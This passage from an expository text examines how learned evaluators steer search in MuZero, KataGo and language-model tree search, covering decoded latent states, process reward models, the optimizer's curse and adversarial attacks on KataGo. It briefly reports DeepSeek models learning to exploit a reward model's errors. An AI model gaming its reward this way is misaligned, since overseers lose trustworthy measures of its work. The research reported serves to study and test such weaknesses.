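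For the agent's usual behaviour, the models' predictions were very accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew as the sequences approached the length used in training (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had generated their data.

The researchers then tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two games. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what the search can discover, because a good strategy that the agent has never tried may get a low score.

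MuZero's search normally played substantially better than its prior alone. To find out how much of this improvement came from the learned model, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates at the leaves with random play inside the model. They tested this search with the learned prior and with equal prior probabilities for every action. With equal priors, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than the same search with the real rules. With the learned prior and enough simulations, it beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

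MuZero's prior helps by keeping the search among actions that the model predicts well, and AlphaZero doesn't need this help. In Cart Pole, Jinke He and colleagues found smaller value errors in lines explored with the prior than in lines explored without it. A high score for an unusual line therefore deserves more suspicion than the same score for a familiar one. Engineers can tell which lines are unusual because the log records the prior for every move.

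### Turning latent states into pictures

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the latent states directly. They trained small agents on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to get up a hill, and used latent states of only four numbers so that they could plot them. States with similar values lay close together. The researchers then traced one successful drive in two ways, first by encoding each real observation and then by encoding only the first and letting g predict the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but they lay in different regions of the plot, as nothing in MuZero's loss keeps them together.

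Researchers have proposed adding two penalties to MuZero's loss. The consistency penalty grows with the distance between a predicted latent state and the encoding of the observation that actually followed. The decoder penalty uses an extra network, the decoder, to reconstruct the observation from the latent state.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used a decoder to turn the states in MuZero's search into pictures for five games: Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In the two board games, the decoded stones were clear after a few imagined moves but blurred after twenty. The pictures for the three Atari games were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not reproduce the ball even from an encoding of the current screen.

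They also decoded part of a search tree from Gomoku. Besides ordinary positions, it contained one in which a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and several in which play continued after Black had won. In one of these, White also completed five in a row, but the value still gave Black the win. The decoded boards for the impossible positions were blurred. Positions beyond the end of the game were more common in larger searches and near the end of a game, when few legal moves remain to explore.

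Guei and colleagues tested how long the result stays correct by running the model for 100 steps past the end of each of 500 games. The values remained accurate for about 10 steps. MuZero has learned a substitute for the code that ends a game in AlphaZero. That code works at any depth, but the substitute works only for a limited number of steps, and researchers had to run this experiment to find the limit.

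### Larger searches in a model with errors

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving at Go as they increased its search time to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and that it matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move, and performance then fell slightly. Similarly, Guei and colleagues found that more simulations continued to help in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell after thousands of simulations.

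One reason for the difference may be that prediction errors cancel more in Go than in Pong. In Go, single predictions became less accurate with depth, but the average of 15 or 30 successive predictions was much closer to the truth, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, averaging changed little because the errors tended to be in the same direction. For example, if the true value is 0.5, predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 average to 0.5, but predictions of 0.7 and 0.6 average to 0.65. A bias that is equal for all moves doesn't change their ranking, but an unequal bias can make the search select the wrong move.

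Guei and colleagues argued that the search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero, an assumption they based on their measurements in the board games. They suggested that accumulated errors may explain the falling scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. The findings of He and colleagues point to another possible cause. The prior matters less in longer searches, so a very long search may spend more of its visits where the model is poor. Neither study tested this explanation.

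A wider search in a learned model can also help a great deal. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examined planners that score whole sequences of actions instead of growing a tree. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% with the same learned score. After the wide search, however, the score's ranking of the remaining candidates made little difference, so a higher success rate is weak evidence that the score ranks good plans correctly.

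### What a decoded picture can establish

If the engineers with the lost rook had been using MuZero, and a perfect decoder had turned each latent state in the log into a chessboard, they would have learned no more than they did from AlphaZero's log. They would have seen the position and its score, but not the reason for the score. The function f computes the value from the latent state rather than from the decoded board, and it may use information that the decoder leaves out.

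With a real decoder, a ball missing from a Breakout picture could mean that the latent state lacks the ball's position, or only that the decoder never learned to draw it. The clarity of Guei and colleagues' Breakout pictures depended on how heavily the two penalties counted in the loss. They also trained the decoder together with the model, so they were studying a MuZero that training had pushed towards states the decoder could draw. This version played slightly better than ordinary MuZero in the board games. In Atari, its score was lower in Breakout (359 against 383) and higher in Ms. Pac-Man (4,529 against 3,733).

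Other researchers train the decoder afterwards and leave the model unchanged. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller whose objective is a distance between vectors of 192 numbers, which "no one can look at". In a simple two-room environment, its decoder reproduced unseen pictures almost perfectly, so errors in the pictures of imagined states could be attributed to the model. On Push-T, the decoder was accurate enough to locate the block, but blur in its pictures could not be treated as evidence about the model. The decoder in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) drew an irrelevant block in the wrong place, and the researchers suspected that the decoder had introduced the error.

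Even when a planner's predictions can be decoded accurately, they may not explain why it fails. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a robot planner's predicted states decoded into images that closely matched the real ones, yet the planner often failed at its task. The researchers concluded that the fault probably lay in the high-level planning, the timing or the choice of subgoals. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Its model already encoded the information needed to reach the distant goals, but the score the planner optimized could not use it. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions performed best on distant goals.

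Training a model to predict its own latent states accurately does not reliably solve the problem. In *VPFlow* (2026), this reduced the prediction error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but success did not improve on any of four datasets, and on one it fell from 79.2% to 0%. The cause was collapse, in which a model encodes every situation in nearly the same way. It can then predict its next state perfectly, but its states are useless for telling a good plan from a bad one. De Vries and colleagues had guarded against this by letting their consistency penalty adjust the predictions but not the encodings they had to match.

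### Models with readable parts

Some designs give the model a structure that people can follow from the start. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes COMET, a MuZero-style program whose latent state consists of separate vectors, or slots, for the objects in a scene. A separately trained encoder finds the objects and stays fixed while the rest of the program learns. The model learns to predict the slots that this encoder produces from the real next image. The policy and value networks give each object a relevance score between 0 and 1.

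An inspector can see from these scores that the value depends mainly on, say, the cube and the gripper, which is more than they could learn from a single block of numbers. But they can't tell from the scores whether moving the cube to the left would raise or lower the value. Vakhitov and colleagues caution that the scores are learned weights, not independently identified causal effects.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) put the rules back into code. A language model wrote a Python program from a description of a game and some recorded play. The program computes legal moves, next states, rewards and when the game ends. Each recorded move served as a test, and the language model revised the program until it passed every test or the budget ran out. MCTS then searched with this program. In 9 of 10 games, the resulting player matched or beat the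 language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

The language model also wrote the value function in Python, so an inspector can read and edit the features that raise a position's score. But the recorded games include only the next state after each move, not the correct values of unfinished positions, so the researchers could not test the value function against them. Instead, they generated several value functions and kept the one that did best in a tournament. A value function can win a tournament and still misjudge positions that never came up in its games.

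## Language-model search: what scores a branch of text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally produces a single answer from beginning to end. An external search uses code, called a search wrapper, to make the model try alternatives. The wrapper prompts the model for several possible next steps, sends each partial answer to an evaluator for a score, and decides which branches to extend and which to drop.

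Each node in the search tree is a piece of text, such as the first three lines of a solution to a maths problem. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the growing text is the whole environment, so adding a given step always leads to the same next state. Unlike MuZero, the wrapper therefore doesn't need a learned model of what follows each move, and an inspector can read every node without a decoder. A chess program has a rule that scores the finished game, but for many kinds of text nobody has such a rule.

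### From best-of-n to tree search

The simplest wrapper is best-of-n. The model writes n complete answers, the evaluator scores them, and the code returns the one with the highest score. A common variant adds up the scores of answers that reach the same result. If two solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and one reaches 15 with a score of 0.8, plain best-of-n returns 15, while the variant returns 12 because its scores total 0.9.

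Beam search scores answers while they are still incomplete. In the version that *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) describes, the model might start by writing 16 possible first steps. The search code keeps the 4 with the highest scores and has the model write 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 again. It repeats this until the answers are complete. It can't return to a branch it has dropped.

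Tree search can return to an earlier step and try another branch. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presented a general framework in which the same language model proposes steps and judges them, and the programmer chooses the search. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. A second prompt has the model judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and the code keeps the five best candidates at each step. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it reasoned in a single pass and 74% with this search. For crosswords, the search backtracked whenever the model judged a remaining clue impossible to fill. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) describes a later method that reached 81% on the Game of 24 with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts.

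Long answers are a problem for an ordinary tree search. If every step has four possible continuations, there are 256 partial answers after four steps and about a million after ten, so a limited budget runs out near the beginning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, addressed this with Width-Limited Tree Search (WLTS), which keeps at most a fixed number of nodes at each depth. In each round, the code finds the deepest level that is already full and considers only nodes at that level or deeper. From these, it picks the node y with the largest value of

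v(y) + c · √(log n(root) / (n(y) + 1))

where v(y) is the average score found through the node, n counts visits and c sets the weight of the exploration bonus. The model writes one more step from that node, the evaluator scores the result, and the code backs up the score as in AlphaZero. Unlike AlphaZero's rule, the formula contains no prior.

WLTS also returns the finished answer with the highest score rather than the most visited option, so one mistaken score can decide the result.

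An optional rule in WLTS stops the search as soon as a set number of finished solutions give the same answer, and returns the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Xu and colleagues tried a threshold of two with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The rule ended 96% of the searches, and the answer was right in about 30% of those. The evaluator influenced which solutions the model finished, but the stopping rule chose the first answer that two of them shared. An inspector who examined only the evaluator would miss this part of the objective.

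### The same search with two evaluators

Xu and colleagues also ran the same search methods with two different evaluators. Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, wrote all the answers. One evaluator was a network trained to score reasoning steps, and the other was Llama itself, prompted to judge its own work. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of maths problems and one set of programming problems. Without search, Llama averaged 39.6%.

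| Search | Trained evaluator | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.9 | 42.5 |
| MCTS | 56.1 | 42.1 |
| WLTS | 62.4 | 45.1 |

Switching from best-of-n to WLTS added about 8 points with the trained evaluator and 5 with the prompted one. Keeping WLTS but switching to the weaker evaluator lowered the score by 17 points. The two WLTS systems have the same search code, so reading it would not reveal the 17-point difference. The evaluator can also determine whether more search helps. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), widening a beam search lowered a Llama model's accuracy with one evaluator and raised it with another.

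### What an inspector can see of the evaluator

| Evaluator | What an inspector can read | What remains in a network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | a number for each step | everything that produced the number |
| Prompted model | the instruction, the verdict and any written reasoning | how the model applies the instruction |
| Written rubric judged by a model | the criteria, their points and the mark for each | how the model decides each mark |
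| Executable tests | every test and its result | nothing |

A process reward model (PRM) is a network that scores each step of a chain of reasoning. The meaning of the score depends on how the training steps were labeled. People can label each step as correct or incorrect. A cheaper method is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach the known answer. This label estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that step, so it can disagree with a human label of whether the step is correct. A model sometimes reaches the right answer from a wrong step, or fails after a correct one.

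*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared PRMs trained on the two kinds of label. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 64.9%, but much worse at finding the first wrong step in a solution, scoring 40.1 against 56.5. A PRM's success at picking answers is therefore poor evidence that it recognizes sound reasoning. Several public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that their scores depended to a large extent on the outcome.

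A Monte Carlo process reward model (PRM) is a forecasting evaluator, and engineers can check its forecast by running more completions from the same step. But they can't tell from the score which features of the step raised or lowered it.

With a prompted model, the inspector can at least read the instruction. Xu and colleagues give the example "Is the existing reasoning correct (Yes/No)?" Their code takes the probability of the word the model chose and makes it negative if the word was "No". An inspector can work out from this formula that a tiny change in the model's judgement can move the score by more than 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. A step scores 0.51 if the model picks "Yes" with a probability of 0.51, but −0.51 if it picks "No" with the same probability.

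The formula doesn't specify what the model counts as correct reasoning. In the crossword experiments, GPT-4 rejected "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", because it mistook the word for a misspelling. Both the instruction and the word were readable, but the mistake came from what the model had learned about English. A person with a large dictionary could find this error, but an expert might need several hours to check the model's verdict on a step in an unfamiliar proof.

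A rubric divides the judgement into parts. A rubric for condolence letters might give 2 points for mentioning the dead person by name, 1 point for giving no advice and 3 points for a warm tone. The inspector can see that tone counts most, find out where a letter lost points, and raise a criterion's weight knowing how the total will change. The inspector can also easily check whether a letter mentions the name. But if the judging model gives full marks for warmth only to letters that mention heaven, the rubric does not show this. Criteria that leave more to the model's judgement therefore leave more of the objective in the model.

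Executable tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. According to Wei and colleagues, this gives search a reliable pass-or-fail score. An inspector can read the tests, predict whether a new program will pass by working through it, and add a test with a known effect. The tests can still be a poor specification of what the programmer wanted. For example, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes a test on the list 3, 1, 2, even though it was supposed to sort any list. Proof checkers, which verify every step of a formal proof, leave fewer gaps of this kind.

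Yao and colleagues argued that Tree of Thoughts makes a model's decisions easier to interpret because the steps are in ordinary language. The steps are readable, as the positions in AlphaZero's log were, but reading them doesn't reveal the criterion used to score them. Suppose a search over condolence letters gives one draft 0.81 and another 0.64. Anyone can read both drafts, but ten readers might suggest ten reasons for the difference, such as length, religion or the use of a first name.

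### Combining the scores of several steps

When an evaluator scores each step, the code has to turn those scores into one score for the whole answer. Suppose path X has step scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and path Y scores 0.7 at every step.

| Rule | Path X | Path Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.8 | 0.7 | X |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.7 | Y |
| Product | 0.288 | 0.343 | Y |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | tie |

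All four rules are in use. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines the last-score, minimum and average rules, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists the product among the common ones. Each takes a line or two of code, and an inspector can work out its effects without running the system. For example, the product rule disadvantages long answers, since ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60 while two steps at 0.8 give 0.64.

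Whether a rule makes sense depends on what the scores mean, which the inspector can't learn from the rule. Zhang and colleagues argue that the minimum and the product suit a PRM that estimates whether each step is correct, since one wrong step can spoil a solution. With Monte Carlo labels, each score is a forecast of the final result. The last forecast is already based on the whole solution, so multiplying it by earlier forecasts counts the same uncertainty more than once. Their tests supported this argument, with the last score working best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the minimum and product working better for PRMs trained on judgements by people or a language model.

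In the example, a score of 0.4 from a PRM with human labels suggests a mistake in X's second step, which makes Y the safer choice. The same score from a Monte Carlo PRM means success looked doubtful at that point, and the later 0.8 replaces it. An inspector therefore needs to know how the developers labelled the training data to tell whether the code uses the right rule.

The log also doesn't show why the second step scored 0.4. An inspector who reads the step might find a wrong sign or a valid but unusual shortcut. To test whether a wrong sign lowered the score, they could correct it and run the evaluator again. If the score rises to 0.9, the sign probably mattered, but this result covers only one step in one solution.

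Tree search needs another rule for passing scores up from the leaves. In their guide for practitioners, Wei and colleagues recommend the average for maths, where individual scores are unreliable, and the maximum for programming, where one program that passes the tests is enough. For answers assembled from retrieved documents, they list the minimum, because such an answer is only as good as its weakest part. Some systems also combine several evaluators. AlphaLLM, which they describe, uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a score for the steps and a score for the outcome. An inspector can read and change the weights, although all three scores may come from networks.

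### One model in every role

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a search in which one model provides all the learned components. This multi-action-value model (MAV) has 2.7 billion weights and was trained on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. Given a position as text, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each.

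The external search is a version of AlphaZero's. Its values and its prior both come from MAV's estimates. A formula in the code computes the prior, giving most of the probability to the highest-rated moves and spreading a little evenly over all legal moves. An inspector can therefore calculate this prior exactly from the estimates, which is not possible with AlphaZero's prior. The drawback is that an error in the estimates affects both the prior and the values. If the model underrates a certain kind of sacrifice, the search rarely explores such moves and scores them too low when it does.

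MAV's values for chess forecast the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish, whereas AlphaZero's forecast the results of games. Schultz and colleagues made MAV's training labels by converting Stockfish's evaluations into chances of winning, using a formula that turns a one-pawn advantage into about 59%. Engineers can therefore check any of MAV's estimates by running Stockfish on the position.

The model assigns probabilities to 64 ranges of winning chances, and the code turns these into one number by taking either the most likely range or the average over all of them. The choice matters for a risky attack that may win, draw or lose, because the most likely result gives little information about the others. Without search, MAV had an estimated chess rating of 2,875 with the most likely range and 2,923 with the average.

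In one variant, MAV also tracks the state of the game. The code supplies a position and a move, and the model writes the next position, the legal moves and, if the game is over, the result. As in MuZero, the code then no longer contains the rules of chess, but MAV's predicted states are boards in text form, so engineers can check each one against the rules. MAV updated the board correctly in essentially all positions from a collection of chess puzzles, and in 99.6% of random positions that would never arise in normal play. If the output breaks the required format, the code gives the node a score of minus infinity so that the search avoids it, but a wrong board in the correct format passes this check.

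External search made MAV considerably stronger at chess, raising its estimated rating from 2,923 to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move, 3,131 with 500 and 3,209 with 2,000. Schultz and colleagues warn that these ratings are not exact, because they are based on Stockfish's ratings from fast games and MAV would be too slow to play at that speed. Search also helped in the other three games, though in Hex the code still handled the rules.

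Schultz and colleagues then trained MAV to carry out a search by itself, continuing its training on a mixture of its original data and search trees written out as text. The resulting model writes an entire tree in one output, with candidate moves, replies, scores and a final choice. In one position, it first rated the wrong move highest, then wrote out what would follow from its three leading candidates and switched to the only winning move. It played better when the researchers asked for larger trees. In a sample of 5,980 positions, 99.6% of the trees had the requested shape.

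An inspector can read the tree from this internal search, but the network writes both the tree and the choice of move, without separate search code. In external search, code calculates the averages and selects the move, so the log records what determined the choice. For internal search, engineers can redo the arithmetic on the written scores and check whether the chosen move follows from them. If it doesn't, something else influenced the choice, but even if it does, the network may have arrived at the move in another way.

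### External search and long reasoning

Developers can make a language model use more computation on a hard question in two main ways, which *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) calls internal and external. Internal methods have the model write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. External methods sample several answers or run a search with a reward model.

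DeepSeek tried both PRMs and MCTS while developing R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them as unsuccessful attempts. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, PRMs were difficult partly because general reasoning has no obvious division into small steps, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of dividing the reasoning by cutting their Qwen3 models' text every 512 tokens, or every 128 for programming, so a "step" can end in the middle of a sentence. DeepSeek also reported that models learned to exploit the PRM's errors. MCTS could improve answers when it used a value model trained beforehand, but DeepSeek struggled to train one good enough for the language model to keep improving through its own searches.

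DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, with written rules that checked the accuracy and format of its answers. These rules produce an unusually clear score, but DeepSeek used it only in training. When R1-Zero answers a new question, no evaluator compares alternatives, so the code contains no score that an inspector could use to explain a choice. The inspector can read the chain of reasoning, but whatever made the model continue one line of thought and abandon another is somewhere in the weights.

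Researchers continued to develop external search in 2026, often to get better answers from small models. In *Taming Speculative Search*, a 3-billion-weight model with PRM-guided search was about as accurate on three sets of maths problems as a 32-billion-weight model. The main drawback is that search is slow. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) reports that tree search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler prompting methods. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, MCTS took 13 times as long as best-of-n, and WLTS took 7 times as long.

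Wei and colleagues report gains of 10–40% over a single answer in maths and programming, where a system can check results reliably, but only marginal gains on open-ended tasks. External search therefore helps most where part of the objective is already in code. Developers have less reason to use it on tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where an inspector might learn most from a separate evaluator. Another survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that explicit search makes reasoning easier to observe but does not by itself guarantee that a system recovers from its errors.

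None of these works measures how often the leading commercial systems run an external search. DeepSeek's experience shows that a major developer could do without external search in 2025, but other companies may have decided differently since.

One system can also combine the two approaches. In experiments with Qwen3, Xu and colleagues turned long reasoning off for the model that wrote the steps and on for the model that judged them, because the search needed accurate verdicts. The code that kept and dropped branches was fully readable, but each score it used came from a language model that had reasoned at length before answering "Yes" or "No".

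## What search does to an evaluator's errors

A search keeps the options with the highest scores. An option can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the more options a search compares, the more likely it is to find one that is badly overrated. However, a larger search can also look further ahead and average more scores for each option, which can correct the same mistakes. A larger search can therefore make a system with a learned evaluator more or less reliable.

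### The optimizer's curse

If a town planner estimates the value of ten equally good bus routes with random errors that average zero, and then chooses the route with the highest estimate, that estimate is almost certainly too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. It gives an example in which three options each have a true value of 0 and are estimated with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average.

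For n equally good options, the winner's average error is

n · ∫ x · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 errors are all smaller than x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains how to compute the integral numerically. The result is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 options, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

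The planner loses nothing by choosing an overrated bus route, because the other nine are no better. The curse also weakens when the options differ a lot. When Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some figures in their paper, they confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. If one route is far better than the rest, the planner chooses it whatever the errors are, so the choice no longer favours routes whose value was overestimated.

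A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the plans' true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the evaluator's errors. On average, half of the winning plan's score is true value and half is error. As the search covers more plans, the winner becomes more overrated but also better, so more search still helps.

This changes if the evaluator makes a few very large mistakes. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a true value of −5 but gets a score of 10. The chance of finding at least one such plan is 1% in a search through 10 plans, 10% in a search through 100, and 63% in a search through 1,000.

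| Plans compared | Winner's score, ordinary errors | Winner's true value, ordinary errors | Winner's true value, with rare large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

Researchers call the decline in the last column overoptimization, which means that the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Engineers who tested this evaluator on 100 random plans would probably not see any of its large mistakes. They would conclude that the evaluator was fairly accurate, which is true for 99.9% of plans.

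Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge, giving the estimate less weight if its error is likely to be large. Suppose plans are usually worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Plan X scores 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and plan Y scores 3 with a typical error of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies X's score by 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 and Y's by 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. The adjusted scores are 1.6 and 0.6, so X ranks higher. If every plan has the same typical error, all the scores shrink by the same proportion and the choice doesn't change.

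Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of this remedy, objected that the remedy depends on knowing the prior and the size of the errors. Most learned evaluators return one number without an error estimate. Even if an evaluator did estimate its own error, that estimate could be wrong on the plans it misjudges most.

### How looking ahead corrects errors

A tree search can revise its first estimate. A reader commenting on the same explanation pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search can take further measurements of the options that look best, to test whether they are that good. AlphaZero's search does this when it returns to a highly rated move and tries the opponent's replies.

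Averaging reduces independent errors. If a move's score is the average of 100 leaf values whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the score's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-looking of 30 equally good moves would be overrated by about 0.2, compared with about 2 if the search scored each move from a single leaf value.

Averaging does not cancel errors that the leaves share. Suppose each leaf's error is the sum of an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.8 and a part with a standard deviation of 0.6 that is the same for every leaf below a move. The error of a single leaf still has a standard deviation of 1, but the standard deviation of the average error cannot fall below 0.6, however many leaves are averaged. Leaves below the same move often share features such as a pawn structure or a weak king, so an evaluator that misjudges a feature in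 one leaf will tend to misjudge it in the others.

Looking further ahead can correct even a shared error if the position changes enough. A chess evaluator may overrate a position because it misses a trapped queen. A few moves later the queen is gone, and almost any evaluator will score the position as worse. If the search reaches checkmate, it needs no evaluator. But if the opponent needs fifteen moves to win the queen and the search looks only ten moves ahead, the evaluator may make the same mistake at every leaf.

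Search therefore tends to correct errors when it averages many fairly independent scores for each option, or when the consequences of a mistake appear inside the tree. It tends to amplify them when it compares many options with little evidence for each, or when the same error recurs throughout a line of play. In ordinary chess and Go, search usually corrects errors more than it amplifies them, which is why longer searches make these programs stronger. But in two of MuZero's Atari games, very large searches lowered the score. An opponent can also change the balance by deliberately leading the game into positions that the evaluator misjudges.

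### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. Wang and colleagues looked for positions that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, misjudged. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Its network started with random weights and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had access to that network's outputs but not its weights.

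The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added code that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. With this fix, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against the same adversary. The researchers could fix the fault reliably because it involved a single recognizable action.

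The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired KataGo, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training budget. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then captured it. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the repaired version running at 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with that many visits. They also tested the adversary against the original version with different amounts of search.

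| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But both are clearly below 97.3%, and KataGo also judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more. Search corrected some of the errors, but slowly. With 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of the games.

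The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. Giving it more than 600 visits per move did not help and may have made it slightly worse, so the adversary probably did not depend on calculating further ahead than KataGo.

During these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end. Often it detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. This pattern suggests that the leaves of its search shared an error. If the value network scores nearly every position before the capture as if the ring were safe, averaging thousands of those scores gives a confident wrong answer. The policy prior may also have steered the search away from the capturing moves, but the win rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

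Two other superhuman programs had the same fault as KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert among the researchers studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack on a replica of AlphaZero, which won 90% of games when the replica didn't search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move.

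### Retraining and the renewed attack

KataGo's developers changed its training because a short rule about passing could not fix the ring problem. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions with the ring attack already under way. The adversary's win rate dropped steadily, reaching 0 wins in 50 games against a network released in May 2023, with KataGo using 32 visits per move.

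Wang and colleagues then continued the adversary's training against the retrained networks, using about half as much computing power again as they had used to create it. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. KataGo had learned to resist the attacks it had practised against, but part of the underlying fault remained.

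The defence did force the adversary to train more for each percentage point of win rate. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit. They also suggested training against whole populations of opponents, or using methods from poker programs, which are designed to leave an opponent little to exploit. In mid-2023, KataGo was harder to beat in this way but still far from safe.

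An inspector could know only part of what the retraining did to the evaluator. The developers could predict that KataGo would do better in positions like the new training examples, but they didn't know which other rings it would still misjudge until the adversary beat it again.

### What the log could not reveal

Go has a written scoring rule, and anyone with a complete log could have checked the arithmetic of KataGo's search. The log of a game KataGo lost would have contained a long series of values above 99%, each computed as the programmers intended. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it to analyse their games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these faults before.

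The researchers found the fault by playing games, and only then knew which positions to compare when looking for it in the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A few groups of values in the network's 26th layer were very different between the two positions. The retrained network differed from the original in much the same places.

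The researchers could find the fault because KataGo's value network is a forecasting evaluator. The network predicted a win, but the game ended in a loss under the rules of Go, so the prediction was wrong. If the network's output had been the only definition of a good position, the ring would have counted as good, and the researchers would have needed some other standard to call it a mistake.

### Process reward models under pressure

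A process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, falls between these cases. In maths, developers can check a final answer, but they often have only the model's score to judge whether an intermediate step is sound. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested such models from two families, Skywork and Qwen, in three ways.

The researchers first edited solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rewording or lengthening a solution should barely affect its score, and in most cases the change was less than 0.1. But when they paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen gave some of the altered solutions very low scores but barely changed its scores for many others, and Skywork lowered its scores less overall. An inspector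 could not have predicted these differences from knowing only that both models score reasoning steps.

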